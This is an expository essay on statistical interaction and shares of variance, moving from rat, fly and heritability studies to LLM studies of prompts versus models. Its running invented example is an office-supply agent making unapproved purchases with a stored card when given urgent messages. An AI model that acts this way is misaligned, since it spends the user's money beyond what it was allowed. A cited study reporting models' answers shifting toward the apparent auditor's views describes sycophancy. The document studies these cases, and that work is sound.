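In the best-known crossed experiment on animal behaviour and upbringing, Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, used two strains of rat. Breeders had selected one strain for doing well in mazes ("bright") and the other for doing badly ("dull"). Some young rats grew up in restricted cages, with only a food box and a water pan, and others in enriched cages with ramps, slides, bells, mirrors and marbles. Normal laboratory cages came in between. Each rat then tried to find its way to food through a series of mazes, and the experimenters counted its wrong turns:

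| Average number of errors | Restricted | Normal | Enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bright** | 169.7 | 117.0 | 111.2 |
| **Dull** | 169.5 | 164.0 | 119.7 |

The bright rats make far fewer errors than the dull rats only in normal cages, where breeders had always kept them. Moving from a restricted to a normal cage reduces the bright rats' errors by 52.7 and the dull rats' by 5.5, an interaction of about 47 errors. Moving from a normal to an enriched cage reduces the dull rats' errors by 44.3 and the bright rats' by only 5.8.

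The result depends heavily on which versions are compared. If Cooper and Zubek had used only the two extreme cages, the bright rats would have improved by 58.5 errors and the dull rats by 49.8. The interaction would have been less than 9 errors, and the experiment would have looked nearly additive, because the two large interactions run in opposite directions and almost cancel. A test of an agent with one very mild message and one desperate message could miss an interaction in the same way, if the trainings differ mainly in how they make the agent respond to messages in between.

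Cooper and Zubek also proposed an explanation based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that stimulation early in life builds up groups of brain cells that fire together. A normal cage may give bright rats enough stimulation but dull rats too little. A restricted cage would then provide too little for either strain, and an enriched cage would provide enough for both. On this account, each strain has its own threshold, and the effect of a better cage depends on whether it raises stimulation above that threshold.

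### Fisher's sense and Hogben's

Tabery argues that Fisher and Hogben had different concepts of interaction. Fisher wanted to know how much of the variation in a population was associated with each cause, and for him an interaction was a departure from additivity that a statistical method could measure. He regarded it mainly as a rare complication that a change of scale could remove. Hogben, who had trained as an experimental embryologist, wanted to know how genes and surroundings affect each other as an organism develops. For him an interaction was variation that arises from the combination of a particular heredity with a particular environment, and he thought it was worth studying for its own sake.

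These two senses continued to cause disagreement for decades. *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008) describes their role in the 1970s dispute over race and IQ, in which Lewontin emphasized the developmental sense. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had applied the statistical methods to racial differences in IQ, replied that his critics were confusing the development of one person with the differences between people.

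Tabery thinks Fisher's measure quantifies the phenomenon Hogben described. In the rat experiment, Fisher's measure is the departure from additivity, which the thresholds produce if Cooper and Zubek were right about them. Tabery's view seems right for the rats, although a departure from additivity can also come from the choice of scale.

The argument that shares depend on the order of counting requires interaction only in Fisher's sense, a departure from additivity. It holds whatever mechanism produces that departure, and fails without one, however intricate the development was. Jensen therefore had a point against the loosest version of the opposing argument, because the effects of genes and surroundings on Northcott's corn were additive even though the corn needed both. Likewise, we can't tell whether a model's training and prompt interact from the fact that they "work together" on every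 response.

Hogben's sense is still useful for prediction. The four cells don't show what would happen with a fifth combination, such as training B with a message that is only slightly urgent, but someone who knew why training B makes an agent respond so strongly to urgent wording could make a reasonable guess.

### How the scale changes the answer

The flies' interaction of 88 depends on counting in facets. Krafka noticed that, except near the extremes of his temperature range, each extra degree removed roughly 10% of a strain's facets. Strains with more facets therefore lost more of them, so percentages might be a fairer comparison. Ultra-bar flies had 2.08 times as many facets at 15 °C as at 25 °C. Low-bar flies would have had 154 facets at 15 °C if they had changed by the same factor, and 101 if they had changed by the same number. They actually had 189, so switching to percentages removes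 more than half of the interaction but not all of it.

With probabilities, the usual alternative is the *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The logarithm of the odds is the *log-odds*. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.01, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each of two causes multiplies the odds by 9. With either cause alone the odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 0.083. With both they are 81 to 99, a probability of 0.45. In log-odds each cause adds 2.20 and both together add 4.39 (twice 2.197), so the causes are exactly additive. In probability the interaction is

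0.45 − 0.083 − 0.083 + 0.01 = 0.29

The event is the same in both calculations. Two people can disagree about whether these two causes interact and both be right if they are using different scales.

Even the sign of an interaction can depend on whether risks are compared as differences or as ratios. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), a guide for epidemiologists, uses lung cancer figures from a study by Hilt and colleagues. The risk was 0.0011 for people who had neither smoked nor been exposed to asbestos, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. On the difference scale, the interaction is 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = +0.0299, so smoking and asbestos together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. On the ratio scale, smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so without an interaction the two together would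 multiply it by about 53. They actually multiplied it by 41, so the interaction on this scale is negative.

Having no interaction in differences and none in ratios is possible only when one of the causes does nothing. Additive differences mean that y11 = y10 + y01 − y00, and multiplying ratios mean that y11 × y00 = y10 × y01. Putting the first into the second and rearranging gives

(y10 − y00)(y01 − y00) = 0

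so at least one cause makes no difference from the baseline. Two causes that both have an effect must therefore interact on at least one of these scales. As the tutorial says, a report of an interaction on some scale or other is then not very informative.

For the office-supply agent, training B and the urgent wording still interact in log-odds. Alone, training B multiplies the odds of an unwanted purchase by 2.6, and the urgent wording multiplies them by 3.1. If these effects simply added in log-odds, the probability of an unwanted purchase with both present would have been 0.14. It was 0.60, which makes the odds about nine times what the separate effects would give, an interaction of 2.21 in log-odds.

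### Interactions that no scale removes

In a *crossover* interaction, a cause raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. In a second fictional example, suppose the operator either says nothing about the stored card or writes that every purchase needs approval. The old model rarely tries to buy anything when the operator says nothing, and the rule mainly alerts it to the card, so it buys more often with the rule. The new model buys readily without the rule but mostly obeys it when it is there, so it buys less often with the rule.

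| Probability of an unapproved purchase | No rule | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **New model** | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The rule raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30 for the old model and lowers it from 0.40 to 0.15 for the new one. No scale that keeps larger probabilities above smaller ones can remove this interaction, because it would have to make a rise equal to a fall. So the rule's effect on this agent's safety depends on which model the agent runs on.

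When a cause has an effect in one setting and none in another, the interaction is equally hard to remove, because no change of scale turns equal numbers into different ones. Krafka's flies may be an example. Ordinary flies, with full-sized eyes, had about 859 facets at 27 °C and no appreciably different number at 15 °C, while the bar-eyed strains had far more facets at 15 °C than at 27 °C. Krafka counted only three ordinary flies at 15 °C, so the evidence is thin. The rats are probably another example. The strains did about equally badly in restricted cages and very differently in normal ones. Tabery points out that the dull rats did slightly better in the restricted cages, but the difference was only about 0.1 of an error, and Cooper and Zubek reasonably dismissed it.

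A change of scale can remove any other interaction in a two-by-two table. In the printer-paper table, each cause raises the probability with or without the other, so we can relabel 0.02 as 0, 0.05 as 3, 0.06 as 4 and 0.60 as 7. The four values keep their order, and the table becomes additive, since 7 − 3 − 4 + 0 = 0. But the only reason to measure purchases this way is to remove the interaction. This is harder to do when each cause has more than two versions, because one scale has to fit all the cells at once.

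### What justifies a scale

The best reason for choosing a scale is usually that it fits the decision that depends on the result, and making the interaction disappear is not reason enough. In the tutorial's example, a drug raises the recovery rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 9% in patients with another. Measured as a ratio, the drug works better for the first group (2.5 times against 2.25). But 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second, so a doctor with only 100 doses should give them to the second. Similarly, in the asbestos figures, removing asbestos prevents about 36 cancers per thousand smokers and about 6 per thousand non-smokers, although asbestos multiplies the non-smokers' risk by more.

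Each unwanted purchase also costs money, so a company that wants fewer of them should measure differences in probability rather than log-odds. The relevant interaction is therefore 0.51.

Log-odds have the different advantage of having no upper limit. Probabilities can't go above 1, so if two causes each raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, their effects can't add up to 1.1. An interaction in probability is inevitable there, and we learn little from it about how the causes work. Log-odds avoid this problem, so they suit someone who wants to find out whether one pattern of effects holds for both rare and common outcomes.

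Knowledge of the mechanism can also support a scale, as Krafka's percentages did for the flies. For an agent, one simple mechanism would be that training B and urgent wording each sometimes trigger a purchase by a separate route, and neither affects the other's route. The chances of avoiding a purchase would then multiply, and the probability of a purchase with both causes present would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.94 / 0.98), or about 0.09. The actual probability is 0.60, which rules this mechanism out. If there is a definite answer about what each run would have done otherwise, at least 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.49 of all runs with training B and an urgent message end in a purchase that needed both. This bound is a share of runs, so it doesn't depend on the scale used to express the probabilities.

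The choice of scale also determines what is being divided. In the example with two ninefold causes, each cause can be given exactly half of the rise in log-odds, whichever is counted first. But if the dispute is about how many events happened, the quantity to divide is the 0.44 rise in probability, and whichever cause is counted second still gets five times as much of it as the first. Anyone who reports that training and instructions "don't interact" should name the scale, and should have chosen it before seeing the results.

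### Interactions missed and interactions imagined

Wahlsten (1990), in *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction*, objected that researchers in human behaviour genetics commonly treated causes as additive when an analysis of variance found no statistically significant interaction. The method has much less *power* to detect interactions than main effects, meaning that it is more likely to miss a real interaction than a real main effect.

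In a two-by-two table, the main effect of training is the average of the differences it makes at each level of the other factor, while the interaction is one difference minus the other. The same random errors enter both, but averaging halves them, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large. Estimating the interaction with the same precision therefore takes four times as many runs. If it is also half the size of the main effect, detecting it equally reliably takes sixteen times as many.

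For example, suppose a different pair of trainings has a weaker interaction. Training B raises the probability of an unwanted purchase from 0.25 to 0.325 after a plain instruction and from 0.25 to 0.375 after an urgent one. The main effect is 0.10 and the interaction is 0.05. With 400 runs in each cell, an experiment would detect the main effect about 99 times in 100 but the interaction only about one time in five. Detecting the interaction four times in five would take about 2,600 runs per cell. A tester who stopped at 400 and reported "no interaction" whenever the experiment didn't detect one would usually be wrong. Reporting the interval would be better, because it would typically extend about 0.09 either side of the estimate and show how uncertain the estimate was.

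Low power also makes the interactions that reach significance look too big. In the same experiment, an estimate has to be at least 0.09 to count as significant, although the true value is 0.05. If many teams run small tests and publish only the significant results, readers will see exaggerated interactions, along with some that are pure chance.

Something like this probably happened with a gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. People carry short or long versions of a stretch of DNA that regulates this gene. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported on 847 young adults in New Zealand. Stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people with at least one short version than in people with two long ones. The study became very well known, and Tabery used it in 2007 as one of his main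 examples. He drew a chain of mechanisms that might produce the interaction, from the making of the protein through the signals between nerve cells to a feedback loop in the brain.

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues re-examined 18 genes that researchers had often linked to depression, including this one, in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. They published their analysis plan in advance. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants they tested affected depression, either by itself or in combination with hardships such as childhood abuse or poverty. Defenders of the original finding can reply that large studies measure stress more crudely than Caspi's team did. Crude measurement could hide a weak interaction, but it is much less likely to hide one large enough to detect in 847 people.

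A plausible mechanism evidently didn't prevent the mistake. It is easy to think of a mechanism once a result seems to need explaining, and the same caution applies to Hebb's groups of brain cells and to any explanation of why training B reacts to urgency. Caspi's team also couldn't assign genes or misfortunes to people, so their study wasn't a crossed experiment in the full sense. Someone testing an agent can assign both causes and check a surprising result with new runs the same afternoon.

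### Whether strong interactions are rare

Some people accept all this but reply that strong interactions are rare, so dividing effects is safe in practice. Fisher took this view after the potato experiment. The animal breeder Jay Lush mentioned Hogben's flies in a footnote to his 1937 textbook, as an extreme case. Jensen agreed, as did the philosopher Neven Sesardic in 2005, and both added that a change of scale could remove the few strong interactions that did occur. The failure of the serotonin finding supports their view.

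Wahlsten's point about power considerably weakens the reply, because a method that often misses interactions will make them look rare. He also warned that changing the scale can hide relationships that are useful in practice, as the drug and asbestos examples show. The biologist C. H. Waddington argued in 1957 that such interactions can't be negligible in evolution, because local races form through the fit between particular genotypes and particular environments.

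The largest body of human evidence comes from twins. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined some fifty years of twin studies covering 17,804 traits. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If twins resemble each other only because the effects of their genes add up, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between fraternal twins. Polderman's team found that 69% of the traits were consistent with this pattern, which seems to strongly support additivity.

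But "additive" there means that the effects of different genes add to *each other*. The studies did not test whether the effects of genes and environments add up, and the pattern can't show whether they do. Suppose part of a trait is a pure interaction, the product *g* × *c*, where *g* is a person's genetic score, *c* is a score for the family home, and the two are unrelated and average zero. Identical twins who grow up together have the same *g* and *c*, so this part of the trait correlates perfectly between them. Fraternal twins who grow up together have the same *c*, but their genetic scores correlate at 0.5, so this part of the trait does too. A trait that consisted entirely of this interaction would therefore fit the simple two-to-one pattern exactly, and the usual analysis would attribute all of it to genes.

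If genes interact instead with experiences that the twins don't share, such as an accident or a particular friend, the product is uncorrelated between twins of either kind. The analysis then counts it as unshared experience and measurement error. The twin data therefore don't show how common strong interactions are in people. To test for an interaction with the environment, researchers have to measure the environment and see whether the effect of the genes changes with it.

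Even a firm answer about whether causes interact in people would be a poor guide to AI agents, because developers deliberately build some interactions into them.

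## Reading a share of variance

Researchers who run many models with many prompts often summarize the results in a sentence such as "88% of the variance is due to the prompt". This means that in one set of runs, with certain models and prompts in certain proportions, 88% of the spread in the results was associated with differences between the prompts. The figure describes the whole set, so it doesn't mean that the prompt supplied 88% of what a model did in any single run. A different mix of models and prompts could give a very different figure.

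### The analysis of variance

The *variance* of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. The *analysis of variance*, which Fisher developed, splits the variance into one part for each factor, one for the interaction between factors, and one for chance.

Suppose requests to the office-supply agent are split equally among the four cells of the table. The average probability of an unwanted purchase is then 0.1825. Agents with training A average 0.04 and agents with training B average 0.325. Both averages are 0.1425 from the mean, so the variance associated with training is 0.1425² = 0.0203. Plain instructions average 0.035 and urgent ones 0.33, both 0.1475 from the mean, so the variance associated with the instruction is 0.1475² = 0.0218.

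Adding the two main effects to the mean gives a prediction of 0.1825 + 0.1425 + 0.1475 = 0.4725 for training B with an urgent instruction, but the actual probability is 0.60. The prediction is 0.1275 too low, and those for the other three cells are off by the same amount, up or down. Squaring 0.1275 gives the interaction's variance, 0.0163. Adding the variances for training and the instruction brings the total to 0.0583, of which training accounts for 35%, the instruction 37% and the interaction 28%.

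Lewontin writes the same calculation for a single organism:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Here Y might be the height of a plant and m the mean height of the population. G is the average height of all plants with the same genotype, and E is the average height of all plants in the same environment. GE is the difference that remains for that combination of genotype and environment after adding these two effects, and e is the remaining individual variation. Lewontin calls the equation a tautology. GE and e are defined as remainders, so the two sides are equal however genes and environments work. Every term is in units of height, so a small environmental term could mean either that the environments hardly differed or that they differed a lot and the plants didn't respond.

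Geneticists call the genetic share of the variance *heritability*. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, distinguish two versions. Behavioural geneticists use broad heritability, which is all the genetic variance divided by the total variance. Breeders and evolutionary biologists use narrow heritability, which counts only the part of the genetic variance that parents pass on to their offspring.

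A heritability of 0.6 for height doesn't mean that anyone owes 60% of their height to their genes, or that a better environment could change height by only 40%. Lewontin thought the second mistake was more harmful, and noted that even some geneticists made it. A trait with a heritability of 1.0 today can still change completely after a simple change in the environment. If that were impossible, he writes, nobody could treat inherited disorders of metabolism.

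### How the mix changes the shares

Lewontin thought geneticists should instead study the *norm of reaction*, the full table or curve that gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The office-supply table is a norm of reaction for an agent. Lewontin drew a series of graphs to show how little a share of variance reveals about such a table. Most of the graphs have one curve for each of two genotypes, with an environmental variable such as temperature along the bottom.

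In one graph, the lines for two genotypes both rise with temperature but cross in the middle, so the genotypes have the same average over the whole range and interact strongly. If the population lived mostly at the cool end, where one genotype consistently does better, an analysis of variance would find a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction. In another graph, temperature makes no difference on average over the two genotypes, but it appears to matter a great deal as soon as one genotype becomes more common.

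He also drew two humped curves that cross, a pattern he says is common for the activity of enzymes that work best at different temperatures. If most of the population lives to one side of the crossing point, genotype and temperature both get large shares and the interaction almost disappears. If the population is spread over the full range, both shares are small and the interaction is large. Lewontin also plotted real data, Dobzhansky and Spassky's measurements of how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures, and many of those lines cross.

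The same thing happens with the office-supply agent. Each row of the next table uses the same four probabilities, and only the mix of requests changes:

| Mix of requests | Training | Instruction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half to training B, half urgent** | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| **Half to training B, 95% urgent** | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| **95% to training B, half urgent** | 5% | 91% | 4% |

The developer's lawyer would like the last row and the user's lawyer the second.

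To see where the reversal comes from, write *p* for the fraction of requests that go to training B and *q* for the fraction that are urgent, and let the two vary independently. The variances are then

training: p(1 − p) × (0.03 + 0.51q)²

instruction: q(1 − q) × (0.04 + 0.51p)²

interaction: p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) × 0.51²

The mix affects each main effect in two ways. When 95% of the requests are urgent, q(1 − q) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, because wording that hardly varies can't account for much variation. The average difference that training makes, 0.03 + 0.51q, rises from 0.285 to 0.5145, because training matters mostly when requests are urgent. If the developer withdraws training A, *p* is 1 and training's share is zero, even though an agent with training B still buys things on 60% of urgent requests.

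The interaction's share also drops from 28% to 4%, even though the interaction in the table stays at 0.51. A small interaction share is therefore poor evidence that causes are additive. Lewontin made this point against people who assumed additivity in general after finding a small interaction in one population.

A share of variance depends on the mix of cases being studied, and Lewontin distinguishes this problem from sampling error, which a larger sample can reduce. A pollster has a definite population in mind and can get a more accurate estimate by asking more people. But collecting a million more requests in the same proportions would only give a more precise share of variance for that particular mix.

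He made an exception for additive causes, arguing that the mix no longer matters for them and that the analysis of variance can recover how they work. He was right about the difference each cause makes, but its share of the variance still depends on the mix. Take the two bricklayers who lay 300 and 200 bricks whatever the other one does, and suppose each of them works on a random half of all days. The first man's share of the variance in daily output is 300² / (300² + 200²), or 69%. If he starts working on 95% of days, his share falls to 30%, although he still lays 300 bricks on each day he works. On days when both men work, he lays 60% of the bricks, which matches neither share of the variance.

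### Removing one source of variation

People often explain a share of variance by what would happen if a factor stopped varying. Lewontin cites Jensen, who described genetic variance as the variation that would be left if everyone had the same environment. On this reading, if training accounts for 35% of the variance in purchases, giving every agent the same training should reduce that variance by 35%.

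In the balanced office-supply example, if every agent gets training A, the probability is 0.02 or 0.06 depending on the wording, and the variance falls 99%, from 0.0583 to 0.0004. If every agent gets training B, the probability is 0.05 or 0.60, and the variance rises 30%, to 0.0756. Giving every agent the same training can make their behaviour less uniform, because training B makes them more sensitive to wording. Lewontin described the same effect in organisms, where giving every individual the more changeable genotype can increase the total variance.

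Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, worked out when the simple reading is correct. In their first invented example, plants with one genotype grow to 5, 10 and 15 units in three environments, and plants with the other grow to 15, 20 and 25. Plants with the second genotype are always 10 units taller, so genotype and environment don't interact. Heritability is 0.60, and giving every plant the same genotype, whichever of the two it is, would reduce the variance by 60%. Heritability therefore has a definite causal meaning in this example, as the proportion of the variance that would disappear if every plant had the same genotype.

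In the second example, the first genotype again grows to 5, 10 and 15 units in the three environments, but the other grows to 27, 20 and 13. Heritability is now 0.503. Giving every plant the first genotype would remove 66% of the variance, and giving every plant the second would remove 34%. The environment's own share is only about 1%, even though it strongly affects the height of both genotypes. Moving from the first environment to the third makes one genotype 10 units taller and the other 14 units shorter, and these changes nearly cancel in the average.

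The two reductions, 66% and 34%, average out to the heritability of 50.3%. Likewise, for the agent, a fall of 99% and a rise of 30% average out to a fall of 35%, which is training's share. The share could therefore be called an average causal effect, but Lu and Bourrat doubt that this average is very useful. The agent illustrates why. The developer can give everyone training A or training B, and neither choice reduces the variance by anything like 35%.

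### What defenders of heritability get right

Lewontin went too far when he ended his paper by calling the quantities useless and asking people to stop looking for better ways to estimate them. Lu and Bourrat list Sesardic among several authors who defended heritability as an explanation of differences within a population, and they give good answers to two of Lewontin's complaints.

One complaint is that a heritability is local, because it depends on which genotypes and environments a population happens to contain. Lu and Bourrat reply with the philosopher Kenneth Waters's distinction between factors that *could* make a difference and factors that actually vary and make one. It is legitimate to ask which actual differences account for the variation in a given population. If almost every user of an agent writes urgently, a manager who wonders why some departments have so many unwanted purchases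 should look at which training each department's agent has, as the 90% in the table's second row indicates.

Their other reply concerns the tautology. We can calculate heritability without knowing what the genes are or what they do, because it describes the sources of variation, not a mechanism. Lewontin could accept this and still object, as he did, that people who want to change something usually need to know more than where the variation comes from.

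A causal reading still requires the effects to be additive, or nearly so, and the causes to vary independently. Lynch and Bourrat discuss an old thought experiment in which a country refuses to send red-haired children to school. The children then read badly, and the usual methods attribute the whole difference to genes, because the genes for red hair are correlated with poor reading. Lewontin gives a more realistic example, in which genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and this discrimination leads to low income. The effect would appear as heritability of economic success.

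Lynch and Bourrat would count an effect as genetic if genetic differences started the chain that led to it, even when the chain passes through other people's behaviour. This result seems odd, but they accept it and think the oddness goes away once we stop treating "genetic" as a synonym for "unchangeable" and stop linking heritability to moral responsibility. Their rule is at least consistent, but applying it to agents would mean attributing to training the effects of any system prompt that an operator wrote in response to that training. Someone who wanted to judge the operator would have to separate the prompt's effects from those of training again.

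Correlated causes are mostly a problem in logs of ordinary use. Suppose 45% of the requests in a company's logs are plainly worded and go to an agent with training A, 45% are urgently worded and go to an agent with training B, and the other two combinations make up 5% each. An analyst who compared only the two trainings would find that training accounts for 83% of the variance, and one who compared only the two wordings would find that wording accounts for 84%. Most of the variance is counted in both figures because training and wording nearly always change together.

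Shares of variance have practical uses when the population is fixed. Narrow heritability helps breeders predict the results of selection, a use Lewontin accepted as legitimate. If the narrow heritability of height is 0.4 and a breeder uses only parents 10 cm taller than average, she can expect the offspring to be about 4 cm taller than average. For an agent, a factor's share measures how much knowing that factor improves predictions of the outcome. When 95% of requests are urgent, knowing an agent's training removes 90% of the squared error in predicting its purchase rate, and knowing only the wording removes 6%. Shares can also help a tester decide whether to spend the budget on more models, prompts or repetitions.

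### Opposite results from the same questionnaire

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested how far a system prompt can move a model's political answers. They gave seven models, each from a different company, a 70-item questionnaire with five possible answers per item. The questionnaire scores a model on four scales from 0 to 100, including an economic and a social scale. Before answering, each model received one of 12 personas or none. The personas were 70 to 250 words long and described an economic left-winger, an economic right-winger, a social libertarian or a social authoritarian, each at three strengths. Ten repetitions of each combination produced 63,700 answers. The personas accounted for 88% of the variance on the economic scale and 93% on the social scale, while the models accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%.

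A few months earlier, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had used the same questionnaire and two others and found almost the reverse. They also tested seven models, but gave them no persona. Instead, they varied the phrase before each statement, which asked for the model's "opinion", "view", "verdict" and so on in ten versions that mean nearly the same thing. On the questionnaire's economic scale, the models accounted for 98.1% of the variance and the phrases for 0.4%. On all five scales for which they list results, the models' share was at least 90% and the phrases' share was under 2%.

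The teams used different sets of models, but that is very unlikely to explain a change from 2.5% to 98%. Bućan and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each team varied. A person who believes that all wealth is theft answers questions about taxes differently from a person who believes in free markets, and so does a model playing those parts. Nobody would expect replacing "view" with "opinion" to change the answers as much. Each team measured a real feature of its own set of runs, so "the prompt explains most of the variance" is true of one set and false of the other.

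For a third study, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and collected 100 responses to each from every model, 12,000 in all. Software scored the ideas for originality, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response, a measure psychologists call fluency.

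| Shares of variance | Prompt | Model | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bućan and colleagues, economic scale** | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| **Bućan and colleagues, social scale** | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| **Sakhawat and colleagues, economic scale** | 0.4% | 98.1% | 1.5% (with repeated runs) | |
| **Haase and colleagues, originality** | 36.4% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
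| **Haase and colleagues, fluency** | 4.2% | 51.3% | 10.8% | 33.7% |

Sakhawat and colleagues ran each model only once with each phrase, so nobody can separate the interaction from chance in their 1.5%.

### Whether the personas built in the low model share

Bućan and colleagues concede that the personas' high share is partly a result of the design, since they chose personas that cover the whole political range. But they argue that the design did not guarantee the models' low share, because that share would have been substantial if some model had given much the same answers under every persona.

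But the shares have to sum to 100%, so when more extreme personas increase the total variance, the models' share shrinks even if the models differ from each other as much as before. As a rough guide, if milder personas had moved every model half as far, while the models' average positions and the random variation stayed the same, the models' share on the economic scale would have been about 9% instead of 2.5%. If the personas had moved the models a tenth as far, it would have been about 56%.

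We can also use the published shares to calculate how much of the variance the models account for when the persona is fixed. On the economic scale, personas account for 88.2% of the variance, which leaves 11.8%. Differences between models make up 10.9 points of this, counting both their average positions and their different responses to each persona. Among runs with the same persona, the models therefore account for about 92% of the variance on average. On the social scale, they account for about 84%. Both figures are much closer to what Sakhawat and colleagues found, and they come from the same 63,700 answers as the headline figure of "under 3%".

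The argument about a resistant model is also wrong because such a model's resistance can show up in the interaction rather than in the models' share. Suppose six of seven models move to 10 on the economic scale with a right-wing persona and to 90 with a left-wing one, while the seventh stays at 50 whatever it is told. All seven average 50 over the two personas, so the models' share is exactly zero. The seventh model's resistance appears entirely in the interaction, which accounts for 14% of the variance. If the seventh model stays at 60 instead, the models' share is still under 1%. When personas pull in opposite directions, as these did, a very low model share is compatible with a model that nobody can move.

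Bućan and colleagues have good evidence from other results that all seven models followed the personas. The interaction's share was only 5% to 8%, and the personas moved each model an average of 24 to 33 points from its usual position, depending on the model. They also say that a model's identity matters mainly through how it responds to each persona, which fits the data better than their headline does.

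Squaring also makes the contrast look larger. A share of 88% is 35 times a share of 2.5%, but variance is in squared units. In points on the scale, which are easier to interpret, the gap is still large. The typical difference between personas was about six times the typical difference between models.

The share also depends on which outcome is analysed. Without a persona, one of the models gave a neutral answer to 82% of the items and another to 6%, a difference that had little to do with where they stood politically. An analysis of how often models take a side would probably have attributed a larger share of the variance to the models.

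### What the prompts ask for

The share of variance that prompts explain depends on what the prompts ask for. In the results on creativity, prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in fluency, the number of ideas a model gives. Haase and colleagues say the low figure was to be expected because none of their prompts asked for more ideas. They accept that they measured how many ideas a model gives by default. GPT-5.1 gave more than 150 on average and Gemini 3 Pro about 14. If one prompt had asked for exactly five ideas and another for a hundred, the prompts' share would surely have been much larger. So the 4% doesn't show that users have little control over the length of a list.

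The 36% also depends on which prompts were chosen. Four of the ten were minor variations on the basic request (a paraphrase, a formatting rule, a different order or spelling mistakes), and these made little difference to originality. Neither an example nor an instruction to think step by step helped much. Most of the improvement came from three prompts: one told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, one suggested fields to draw ideas from, and one told it to avoid generic ideas. Without those three, the prompts' share would have been far smaller.

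Haase and colleagues report a narrow 95% interval for the prompts' share, from 35.8% to 37.1%. They calculated it by resampling the responses within each combination of model and prompt, so it shows only how much the share might change if the same models answered the same prompts again. Most readers would want to know how much the share would change with ten other prompts, which the interval doesn't show.

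Their data also show a version of Lewontin's point about fixing a factor. The variance in originality between models was 0.037 with the basic prompt. It was three times as large, 0.112, with the "most creative person" prompt, because some models responded to the flattery much more than others. A measurement of how much models differ in creativity therefore depends heavily on which prompt they are all given.

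Even small changes to the question can reverse the order. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, a study on the programme of the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Crainic, Yee and Koh examined the use of language models as stand-ins for people in surveys. They took three questions from a 2024 American election survey and varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question and several other settings, using six models in all. On gun control, the framing accounted for 16% of the variance and the model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, with the same models and the same kinds of prompt, the model accounted for more than any other setting.

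The "prompt" in such studies can also include features that neither the personas nor the ten phrases varied. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the language of the test, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answers each added significant variance for most models. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only who seemed to be asking. All six models leaned left by default, but their answers shifted a lot when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The tiny share for wording that Sakhawat and colleagues found is good evidence that a tester can choose any of their ten phrases, but it is little evidence about users, who differ in much more than word choices such as "view" or "opinion".

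### Single runs and whole models

The share of variance due to chance depends on whether we analyse single outcomes or averages. The office-supply shares of 35%, 37% and 28% leave out chance because they describe the probability of a purchase in each cell. If we instead analyse whether each request leads to an unwanted purchase, keeping the same four probabilities and mix of requests, chance accounts for 61% of the variance, training for 14%, the instruction for 15% and the interaction for 11%. Bućan and colleagues combined 70 answers into each score, which averages out most of the randomness and helps explain why repeated runs account for only 1% of the variance in their study. An agent's unwanted purchase is a single event, so its randomness isn't averaged out.

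The "model" factor in these studies covers more than the developer's training. Haase and colleagues point out that theirs combines the architecture, the training data, the post-training, the default settings, any built-in system prompt and the servers. The personas were in the system prompt, which the operator normally controls, so the 88% doesn't measure users' influence. To measure what training contributes to the variation, researchers have to change one model's training and keep everything else the same. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, varied both further training and the phrasing of the prompt, and found that the two could shift a model's political scores separately and together.

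## Crossing training with instructions in language models

Several research teams have varied both the model and its instructions. Some compared models from different companies. Others trained the same model in different ways, which takes more work but gives better evidence about the effects of training.

### One persuasion prompt in four companies' models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how well chatbots change people's minds. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people and gave each one of two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some people talked with a chatbot running on one of four models, and a comparison group mostly watched an unrelated video. The chatbot had either a plain prompt, which only told it to persuade the person, or an information prompt,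 which told it to persuade with information. They assigned the models and prompts at random, so this was a crossed design.

The next table gives the percentage-point rise in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with people who hadn't talked to a chatbot. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 18.5 (16.2 to 20.8) | 19.2 (16.8 to 21.6) | +0.7 |
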